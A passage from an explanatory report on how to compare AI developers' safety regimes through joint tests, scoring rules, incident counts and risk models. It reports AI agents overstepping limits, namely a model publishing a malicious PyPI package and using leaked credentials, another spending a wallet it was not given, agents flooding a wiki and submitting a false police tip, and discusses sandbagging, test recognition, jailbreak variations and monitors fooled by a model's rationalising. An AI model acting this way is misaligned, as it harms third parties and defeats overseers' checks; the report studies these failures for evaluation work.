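A separate part of the exercise tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. Two other AI models judged the results, and people checked them. The judges' original instructions listed only ways to fail, and the judges sometimes reported failures when the outcome was good, so the testers rewrote the instructions to define success as well. People could also disagree about what counted as safe. If a user asks an agent to send personal data to a doctor, testers need to decide beforehand whether the agent should remove details that identify the patient.

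The network has since concentrated on agreeing how to test. NIST (2026) reports a "preliminary consensus" on automated evaluation after members met companies and other technical organisations in San Diego in December 2025. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), released a guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. It does not appear to have published a fourth joint test.

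### When rivals test each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models, so they were comparing models, not whole regimes. OpenAI warned that it was not attempting an exact comparison, because it knew its own models better and had different access to them.

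In one test, OpenAI tried jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving help it should refuse. It took 60 forbidden questions and tried about 20 variations of each, such as translating or encoding the question. An automatic grader scored the answers, and the main result was based on the most harmful tenth. The two Claude models scored slightly below OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

OpenAI's staff then read many of the answers and concluded that most of this gap came from mistakes by the grader. In one case, a landlord wanted a polite way to turn away families and disabled people. Sonnet 4 refused outright, which the grader correctly marked as safe. Opus 4 advised the landlord to judge every applicant by the same lawful criteria, such as income and rental history, and the grader marked this as a failure. The grader made similar mistakes about every model, but more often about the Claude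 models. Adding more questions to a test does not average out errors like these, because they consistently count against one developer's way of declining a request.

The attacks may also favour one company. In another test, OpenAI reused conversations in which its red team had persuaded particular OpenAI models to break their instructions. The Claude models did better than o3. OpenAI said this was to be expected because the conversations targeted its own models. A red team that had spent as long on Claude would probably have found different weaknesses. An assessor who tests a candidate only with attacks developed against the reference will tend to overestimate the candidate's safety.

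A good score can also have an innocent but temporary cause. The Claude models resisted some attacks in languages such as Guarani, apparently because they did not understand those languages. They might lose that protection as their language skills improve.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests gave different impressions of o4-mini. It was among the generally very robust models in OpenAI's jailbreak test. In Anthropic's simulated scenarios, however, o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than o3 to cooperate with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Both results could be right, since a model may recognise a disguised request but be too helpful in a longer or more realistic scenario. An assessor who had only one of these test suites would have been misled about the model.

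### What counts as a success

OpenAI also tested how often the models made up facts. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. Suppose one model answers 30 questions out of 100 and gets 15 wrong, while another answers 90 and gets 30 wrong. The first model gives half as many wrong answers, but half of its answers are wrong, compared with a third of the second's. An assessor can therefore rank either model first by choosing whether to report the number of wrong answers or the share of answers that are wrong.

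Scoring rules also differ in how much consistency they require. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, to check whether the models get such questions right every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The five best models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. When the scoring required correct answers across repeated tries and close variants of each question, the same models averaged 86%, and their failure rate rose from about 3% to 14%. With a pass mark of 90%, a typical model in this group would have passed under the single-try rule and failed under the consistency rule.

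The right rule depends on the danger. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of finding a way into a computer system each time it tries, and each try is independent. Its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − 0.1)^*k*

which comes to 65% for ten tries. An attacker who can tell when an attack has worked needs only one success, so this figure matters more than the 10% average. If developer A reported the first figure and developer B the second, A's model would look more than six times as capable even if the two were identical.

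Someone trying to make a pathogen may not be able to tell good instructions from bad, and may have materials for only one attempt. In that case, the success rate on a single try is more relevant. Safeguards need the strictest rule because an attacker can keep trying. A model that refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time has about a 63% chance of complying at least once in 100 independent attempts.

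### When testers try harder on one side

How hard testers try to elicit a model's abilities can change a result as much as the scoring can. In their 2024 pilot, the three institutes also gave Llama a reading test in which some questions had no answer. The British team scored it at 73.3, the Singaporean team at 77.5 and the American team at 82.7. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining the instructions. If this had been a test of dangerous knowledge with a cut-off of 80, only the American team would have flagged the model.

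An assessor cannot reliably solve this by giving every model the most elaborate instructions. When Seah and colleagues asked Model E for step-by-step reasoning, its Intercode score fell from 67.5% to 62.0%. Extra computing power does not reliably help either. When Model E failed a Cybench task, it had usually used up its computing allowance, but doubling the allowance hardly improved its success rate because it tended to repeat approaches that had already failed.

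A missing tool can also make results hard to interpret. When the testers removed a tool for running Python code, both models often found other ways to run the code, but on Intercode Model E used about 13 times as much of its allowance and Model F about 120 times as much. If the allowance had been smaller, the testers could easily have mistaken the lack of a tool for a lack of ability.

The fairest approach is probably to give testers the same amount of time to get the best out of each model, let them choose different settings, and publish the results for several settings as well as the best. If two developers are involved, each can test both models:

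| | Developer A's model | Developer B's model |
|---|---|---|
| A's testers | 80 | 75 |
| B's testers | 70 | 65 |

In this invented example, A would normally publish a score of 80 and B a score of 65, so A's model would seem 15 points more capable. The full table shows that the models differ by only 5 points. The other 10 come from A's testers, who get higher scores out of either model. Anyone comparing only the published scores would therefore overestimate how much more dangerous A's model is.

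Google acknowledges that others may put much more effort into bringing out its models' abilities than it does when assessing risk, and concludes that its evaluations need to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it does not expect anyone to put in much more effort than its own staff. For biological weapons or cyberattacks, matching another developer's elicitation effort is not enough to show that a test would catch a dangerous model, because a determined attacker might try harder than both developers.

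### Models that recognise a test

Better elicitation may not help if a model withholds its abilities on purpose, which developers call sandbagging. A model that recognises a test might also behave better than usual, which would hide a tendency to deceive users or break rules. Bengio and colleagues found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes both problems more pressing.

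A difference in how realistic two test suites are could look like a difference in safety. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 6% of tasks it believes are real and 1% of tasks it believes are tests. It recognises 20% of the tasks in one suite as tests, and 90% of those in a less realistic suite. The model would break its rules in 5% of tasks in the realistic suite and 1.5% in the other, even if the tasks were equally tempting. The developer using the less realistic suite would seem to have a safer model.

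The companies address this problem in different parts of their frameworks. In April 2026, Google introduced a tracked level for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches this level if it understands its circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control. Google then reviews the risk periodically, including the risk from high-stakes use inside the company. OpenAI lists sandbagging as a research category and plans either to find a test method that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper limit for the model's true score. Anthropic warns that future models may be better at detecting and manipulating tests. Once models do much of the risk assessment, Anthropic wants developers to consider whether the models have tampered with the evidence.

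Assessors can make tests harder for models to recognise. Seah and colleagues recommend copying the formats of real platforms such as GitHub, partly for this reason. Their own tools only simulated actions, however, because real actions could have caused harm. They also recommend recording an agent's reasoning, which may reveal unsafe thinking even if the outcome is harmless. It is useful to the assessor if a model mentions being tested, but a model may notice a test without mentioning it.

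An assessor can also run the same tasks with and without obvious signs that they are a test. If a model scores 40 when told it is taking a dangerous-capability test and 52 when the tasks look like ordinary work, the higher score better reflects its ability. Even that score may be too low if the model recognized the disguised tasks as a test. Training the model briefly on correct answers can sometimes reveal an ability it was withholding, but this requires access that rivals and outside assessors rarely have. Without that access, they have to add a margin for possible hidden ability, with little evidence of how large it should be.

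Keeping the questions secret prevents a model from scoring well just because it saw the answers during training. Rivals may be reluctant to share their best questions, for the same reason they do not share their models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a trial of testing in cryptographically secure environments. This could let an outsider run private questions on a private model without either side revealing what it holds to the other. It would not stop the model from recognising a test, because the model still has to read the questions.

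## Comparing incidents and other outcomes

An outcome metric measures what happened rather than which rules a developer followed. Its advantage is that a model that recognises a test can distort the test's result, but can't change how many people a regime failed to protect. If developer A's models contribute to fewer disasters than developer B's, an assessor can tell which regime protected people better without understanding either company's thresholds or classifiers. An outcome reflects all the safeguards together, like the *E. coli* test at the end of a beef plant's production line.

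Deaths, injuries and damage are the most direct evidence of expected harm, but AI has caused too few catastrophes to compare. An assessor can instead compare near misses, or intermediate outcomes such as how much an AI system helps a novice in a laboratory or how many hours a skilled attacker needs to defeat a classifier. These data are easier to collect, but estimating expected harm from them requires more assumptions. For example, doubling the hours needed to defeat a classifier doesn't halve the number of deaths, because some attackers would never have tried and others have plenty of time.

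### What a clean record can show

Suppose a regime has gone *n* system-years without a catastrophe, where a system-year is one AI system in service for one year. If catastrophes happen independently at a constant average rate λ (lambda) per system-year, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ*n*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05

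λ*n* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

λ ≈ 3/*n*

An assessor needs about 3,000 system-years without a catastrophe to show that the catastrophe rate is below 1 in 1,000 per system-year. Thirty frontier systems would take a century to accumulate that many.

After ten system-years without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the catastrophe rate is 0.3 a year, or one every three or four years. Two regimes could both have that record even if one were 300 times as dangerous as the other, with a rate of 0.3 a year rather than 0.001.

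When millions of people use a model, its developer can reasonably count a year of service as millions of trials for mishaps that arise separately in each conversation. This doesn't work for a flaw that every copy of the model shares, because an attacker who finds it can exploit all of them. The calculation also assumes a constant rate of incidents, and a clean record with last year's model is weak evidence about a more capable one.

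### How many incidents it takes to tell two regimes apart

If both regimes have had incidents, the assessor can compare their rates. Suppose the regimes have had equal exposure and *N* incidents in total. The candidate's expected share of those incidents is 1/2 if the two rates are equal, and 2/3 if the candidate's rate is twice the reference's.

The assessor wants only a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none (a two-sided test) and an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84, so the number of incidents required is approximately

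*N* = [(1.96 × √(1/2 × 1/2) + 0.84 × √(2/3 × 1/3)) ÷ (2/3 − 1/2)]²

= [(0.98 + 0.40) ÷ 0.167]² ≈ 68

or roughly 70, since the formula is an approximation. If the true rates were 1 and 2 per thousand system-years, each regime would need about 23,000 system-years to produce that many between them.

The number of incidents needed to support a finding of equivalence depends on the equivalence margin. If the regimes are in fact equally safe and the margin allows the candidate's incident rate to be up to double the reference's, a similar calculation gives about 65 incidents. If the margin allows the candidate's rate to be at most 20% higher, the assessor needs about 950.

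### Why the method works for driverless cars

Crashes are common enough for this kind of comparison, and cars record how far they travel. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at the driverless taxi company Waymo published *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. The paper compares the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars up to January 2025 with those of human drivers in the same areas, on similar roads and in similar vehicles.

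At intersections, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer collisions with other vehicles in which someone reported an injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and 91% fewer in which an airbag went off (76% to 98%). Even the low ends of these intervals show a large advantage. Waymo has an interest in a favourable result, but American rules require companies to report such crashes to the government, so outsiders can check the incidents it counted.

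Deaths are harder to compare because they are much rarer. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, started from an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. The 3/*n* rule gives the same figure. At the human rate, the expected number of deaths over 56.7 million miles is about 0.6, so having none would prove little.

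AI has no agreed unit of exposure comparable to the mile in road safety. An assessor could count conversations, tasks or hours of work by an AI agent, but an hour spent inside a power company's network exposes the public to more danger than an hour of homework help.

### What counts as an incident

An assessor who relied on official reports would also find that the regimes define incidents differently. The EU's code of practice covers "serious incidents", while California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers "critical safety incidents". New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's definition but sets a shorter reporting deadline.

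| | EU code of practice | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a model's weights | Counts as a serious cybersecurity breach | Counts only if it leads to death or injury | As in California |
| A developer loses control of a model | Counts if it leads to one of the listed harms or breaches | Counts if it causes death or injury | As in California |
| A model deceives its developer to evade monitoring | Doesn't count without a listed harm or breach | Counts if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it | As in California |
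| Deadline for the first report | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |

One case from this year would probably count as an incident in the EU but not in California. During a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious software package on PyPI, a public site that supplies most of the code Python programmers download. Anthropic reported in September that fifteen systems installed the package and that the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. This looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, but it caused no reported deaths or injuries.

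The deadlines generally start when the developer learns of an incident or of its model's part in it, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents can go a long time without having to report any. The EU code, however, calls for developers to search police reports, news and social media, and to make it easy for users to report problems. It calls for data on near misses only in reports on serious incidents, so a company with many near misses but no serious incidents would have nothing to report under that provision.

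California will anonymise and aggregate the reports in its annual public summary. That may encourage companies to be frank with the state, but outsiders will not be able to use the summary to compare developers.

### Why the published counts mislead

The number of incidents a developer publishes is the product of four quantities:

published incidents = exposure × incident rate × share detected × share published

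Only the incident rate describes how often things go wrong. In this invented example, the developer with the lower rate publishes more incidents:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks carried out by agents | 20 million | 10 million |
| Incidents per 100,000 tasks | 1 | 4 |
| Incidents that happen | 200 | 400 |
| Incidents detected | 160 (80%) | 40 (10%) |
| Incidents published | 80 (half of those detected) | 10 (a quarter of those detected) |

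Developer A publishes eight times as many incidents, although its agents are only a quarter as likely to cause one.

Incident counts depend on detection and disclosure, as OpenAI's record shows. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026. Most happened in May or June, but OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. In one June case, which OpenAI learned of in September, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used the funds to complete a task. An assessor who counted OpenAI's known incidents at the end of June would have missed most of the ones that happened that month.

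OpenAI has since blocked models from using the live internet during training and evaluation, which should reduce the number of incidents. It has also extended its monitoring to all its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, which should increase the number it finds. If its count rose next year, outsiders couldn't tell from the count alone whether its agents had become more dangerous.

Outside pressure affected what OpenAI published. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, it published six cases, the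 first under the new framework (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). The rise in its published count that month is therefore poor evidence that misbehaviour increased.

Anthropic's count also grew when the company searched more widely. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic noticed a set that the scan had missed, and found a fourth incident there. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an initial filter that passed 9.2 million to Claude for review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A count that stops growing as the search widens deserves more trust than one from a single quick search.

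A wider search can still turn up milder cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes models submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around restrictions on data, and exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic considers these much less severe than the earlier incidents and says the known cases had minimal impact. The report groups them into four categories, so an assessor can't sensibly compare that number with OpenAI's 19 individual cases.

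In one such case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Probably no one would have counted the incident if Anthropic had not looked or had kept quiet.

Some kinds of misbehaviour are also harder to detect than others. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event. These would have caught its other main incidents but missed the PyPI attack. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, so the monitor classified the attack as harmless. Anthropic's live monitors did catch the behaviour. A developer that relied only on after-the-event monitors could record few incidents because its models were good at rationalising what they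 did.

### Making counts comparable

The assessor has to decide what counts as one incident. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven test runs, because Claude attacked the same company in four runs of one test. The same outside partner built all the tests, and in each case a misconfiguration left internet access open. The seven runs therefore provide much less evidence about how often Claude attacks real systems than seven unrelated events would.

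Incident rates are easier to compare when the number of runs is known. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access deliberately enabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21% (95% confidence interval roughly 11% to 35%). AISI could give the same challenge to another developer's model and compare the rates, preferably on a realistic simulated network. But Claude Mythos 5 was running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models, so the 21% describes the model's behaviour in one kind of task, not the protection given by Anthropic's regime.

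An assessor also needs to estimate how many incidents a search misses. Two teams could search the same records independently. If one finds 20 incidents, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's incidents. If it has also found half of all incidents, there are about 30 in total. This estimate will be too low if both teams tend to miss the same well-hidden cases.

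Anthropic's largest search offers a crude check of this kind because the company already knew of four incidents, and the search found all of them. That is encouraging, but it is also consistent with a search that misses about half of such incidents (95% confidence). The company also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search. METR's investigation, for which Anthropic has agreed to share transcripts and let employees disclose confidential information, could provide a more independent check.

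### What a trial with 153 novices could show

An experiment avoids many of these problems because the researchers control exposure and look equally hard for results in each group. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory skills that could be misused. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, run without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

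The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The result is compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The chance was low because telling apart rates that differ by a factor of two takes roughly 70 events, as calculated earlier, and this trial produced nine. A repeat with an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2% would need about 320 people in each group, for a total more than four times this trial's.

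Other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks and a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI increased success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. An assessor should give less weight to an analysis chosen after seeing results, but should not ignore it and report that AI made no difference.

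The trial therefore makes a very large benefit unlikely for similar people using those models on these tasks. It would not establish equivalence under a margin that allowed AI to at most double novices' success, because the interval includes larger increases. It also can't support claims about today's models, which are far more capable. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, because newer models specialised in biology make fewer errors, novices may get better at using AI, and developers can add tools that automate laboratory work. However, the trial was easier than a real attempt in one respect, because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

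To compare two safety regimes, researchers would have to assign novices to the two developers' products with the safeguards switched on. The trial would measure only how much each product helps someone who tries to misuse it, so the assessor would still have to estimate how many people would try. The trial would also not measure the danger from stolen weights.

Measuring the effort needed to defeat a safeguard is cheaper. The assessor can pay several red teams to attack both developers' safeguards, with half of the teams starting on each so that practice does not favour one developer. If a team defeats developer A's classifier after 10 hours and gives up on B's after 40, the assessor knows only that B's would have taken that team more than 40 hours. Recording the B result as 40 hours would understate B's advantage. Leaving it out would be worse, because the average would then include only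 successful attacks.

### Do near misses predict catastrophes?

Near misses would make up for much of the shortage of data if regimes with fewer near misses also had fewer catastrophes. Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance official, argued in 1931 that for every major workplace injury there were about 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injured no one. He thought that they shared the same causes, so preventing the small accidents would prevent the large ones.

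Anthropic's experience gives this idea some support. The company attributes its incidents to recklessness and to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing. Anthropic had already seen milder forms of both, such as when Claude Mythos Preview used low-level access to a computer to search for users' credentials. Anyone tracking such cases would have known what kind of failure to expect, although Anthropic says its testing before release did not show how severe the failures could be.

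The explosion at BP's Texas City oil refinery in March 2005 is evidence that minor incidents can be a poor guide to the risk of major ones. It killed 15 people, although BP's rate of personal injuries had been improving. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken this improvement for a sign that it was managing the risk of major accidents well. Measures that prevent falls don't necessarily prevent explosions. Similarly, an incident in which an AI agent submits forms without permission provides little evidence about whether a terrorist could get a model's help with a pathogen.

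Deception also makes incident counts harder to interpret. Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight in its four incidents, but a model that did hide its actions might leave few detectable near misses before it caused serious harm. A falling count could therefore mean that the model had become either safer or better at concealment.

The relationship also depends on how each regime handles a failure once it has begun:

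catastrophe rate = near-miss rate × chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe

Near misses here include every event that could have become a catastrophe, even the few that do. If developer A has 100 near misses a year and 1 in 10,000 becomes a catastrophe, its yearly catastrophe rate is 0.01. If developer B has 20 and 1 in 500 becomes a catastrophe, its rate is 0.04. B has four times the risk despite having a fifth as many near misses, perhaps because it blocks minor errors well but can't shut down an agent quickly. Nobody can yet directly measure the fraction of near misses that become catastrophes, since that would require a record of catastrophes.

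Near misses are therefore more useful for finding out which safeguards failed and which held than for ranking regimes. An assessor should also ask who was responsible for the safeguards that held. The false tip in Philadelphia never reached detectives because the police website marked it as spam. That protection came from outside Anthropic's regime, and another website might not have had it.

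## Comparing regimes with a shared risk model

When a harm is too rare to count, an assessor can estimate it by breaking it into steps. Someone tries to misuse an AI model, gets help from it, carries out an attack that works and does a certain amount of damage. The assessor estimates each step under both regimes and multiplies:

expected harm per year = attempts × share that get help × chance of success × damage per success

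Different safeguards affect different terms in the risk model. A classifier reduces the share of attempts that get help, account checks may also discourage people from trying, and quick detection can limit the damage. The model always gives its result as expected harm, the measure of risk in the definition of equivalence, so an assessor can compare two developers that share almost no safeguards.

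### One strong filter or two weaker layers

Suppose regime A has a filter that stops 95% of harmful attempts. Regime B's filter stops only 80%, but B also checks who its customers are, and those checks stop 75% of harmful attempts when tested alone. If the two layers fail independently, the checks also stop 75% of the harmful attempts that get past the filter. B then lets through 20% × 25% = 5% of harmful attempts, the same share as A.

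The hazard is ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment. The assessor assumes 2,000 attempts a year under each regime, a 10% chance of success for anyone who gets help, and $5 million of damage per success. The equivalence margin is $25 million a year, so B passes if its expected damage is at most $75 million.

| | Regime A | Regime B, layers fail independently | Regime B, layers fail together |
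|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Beat the filter | 100 (5%) | 400 (20%) | 400 (20%) |
| Also beat the account checks | No checks | 100 (25% of 400) | 300 (75% of 400) |
| Successful attacks | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Expected damage | $50 million | $50 million | $150 million |

In the last column, the checks stop only 25% of the people who get past the filter. B then fails because it lets through 15% of attempts, three times A's share.

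That could easily happen, because someone who can disguise a request well enough to fool a classifier can probably also get hold of a stolen account. The checks might stop 87.5% of the people the filter would have stopped anyway and 25% of the rest, which still comes to 75% overall. B's test of the checks alone would then give the same result in both columns. To tell the columns apart, the assessor needs a red team to attack both layers and has to count how often the checks stop someone who can already beat the filter.

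Steps can depend on each other in the same way. B's checks might scare off half of the 2,000 people, but only those who would have failed anyway. The damage would then stay the same, even though the model would seem to predict half as much.

Common-cause failures also upset the multiplication. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper about protection systems at CERN's particle collider, shows that when each barrier is reliable, even a small common cause can account for most of the joint failures. Suppose each of two layers fails 1% of the time for its own reasons, and a shared flaw defeats both 0.1% of the time:

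0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011

The layers then fail together about 11 times in 10,000 instead of once, and the shared flaw causes ten of those 11 failures.

Having separate teams build the layers does not guarantee that the layers will fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programs that different people had written to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat of the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, and these programs also often failed together. A filter and a monitor that run on the same language model may therefore share many blind spots. B's layers check different things, the text of a request and the identity of the customer. This should help, but not against someone who can fake both.

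### SaferAI's models of cybercrime

The most detailed public models of this kind come from SaferAI, the non-profit that scored the companies' frameworks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each has four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage. The chance of success is calculated by multiplying the probabilities of success at each step of the attack, with the steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics.

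Murray and colleagues could base their estimates for a world without AI largely on past attacks. But no dataset links an AI model's test scores to extra crime, so they asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the link, and nine took part. The experts considered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, and estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve increasingly difficult benchmark tasks. Each expert made about 50 estimates, giving a range and a reason for each. The experts then discussed and revised their answers.

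This took so much of the experts' time that Murray and colleagues used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the other eight scenarios. The model simulated five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked for implausible answers.

A Monte Carlo simulation combined the estimates. Each run picked one expert, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and calculated the yearly loss. Thousands of runs gave a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure.

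With the best AI of autumn 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios. They fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, partly because the AI estimators thought that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The estimators also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which removed the rare, very large losses that had raised the baseline's average. An assessor who looked only at the totals could mistake the effect of these narrower ranges for evidence that AI reduced the harm from espionage.

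The human and AI estimators both worked on the small-business scenario. Their probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but the AI's figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. After the simulation multiplied everything together, the increase in risk could be more than ten times as large with the human estimates. A few very high human estimates strongly influenced that result. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

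For an assessor, the most important thing the models leave out is safeguards. The models assume that attackers can use all of the AI's capabilities, because even leading systems could still be jailbroken. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. An assessor comparing two developers would need a value of that factor for each.

### Adding safeguards to the model

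In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) include such a factor. They estimate how much extra cybercrime a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would cause each year, depending on who could use it. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

| Who can use the model | Extra harm if cybercrime costs $100 billion | $500 billion | $1 trillion |
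|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's service | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the service with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

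Each row is in effect a different regime, and the rows differ because of multipliers that Anterola and colleagues chose themselves. For example, they assume that filters remove 40% of the harm from the least skilled criminals and that vetting removes 99.9% of it. They acknowledge that they have no measurements to support these figures, so the numbers that distinguish one regime from another are the ones in the model with the least evidence behind them.

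Some of the shared inputs are also uncertain. Anterola and colleagues put the chance that a skilled gang succeeds with the AI's help at 60%, because Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six runs out of ten. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 88%. They also multiplied estimates for seven attack stages from SaferAI's ransomware scenario and got 8.4%, about a seventh of their 60% estimate. Errors compound when estimates are multiplied, so if each of the seven were 10% too low, the product would be less than half the true figure.

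These risk models also go out of date quickly. For SaferAI, an AI that could solve every task in its two benchmarks was still a future possibility. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had ruled out one of those benchmarks, Cybench, as a measure of risk because leading AI models already solved about 93% of it.

### Biological attacks

Biological attacks are harder to model because sophisticated ones have been rare. Righetti's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) draws on historical cases, expert judgement and rates of comparable events. It considers an AI that raises the share of science graduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and also helps them plan attacks. The yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year.

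*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Both studies find that the risk rises roughly five- to sevenfold, but they cover different events and different AI abilities, so the similarity is weak evidence that either is right.

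Experts' forecasts can occasionally be checked against results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts of the 153-novice laboratory trial described earlier with the trial's results. Superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records, were more accurate than the biology experts. After the superforecasters and experts saw the results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of the risk of an outbreak moved closer together. An assessor should probably consult some good forecasters as well as specialists, but agreement among them would not show that the outbreak estimates were accurate.

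Anterola and colleagues chose not to give a figure for biological risk. Nobody can observe how often people attempt such attacks, how often they succeed or how many people a success would kill, so nobody can correct the estimates against data. The model's structure is also uncertain, because an attacker may be able to obtain a pathogen in several ways, such as synthesising it or taking it from a clinical sample. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19%, so a model with only one route would understate the chance of obtaining the pathogen by almost half.

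### Should companies set numerical limits?

Most company frameworks set no numerical limit on risk, though some put a number on the harm. The version of xAI's framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed refers to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but gives no maximum acceptable probability for such an event. An assessor could calculate the residual risk under that framework but would have no company limit to compare it with.

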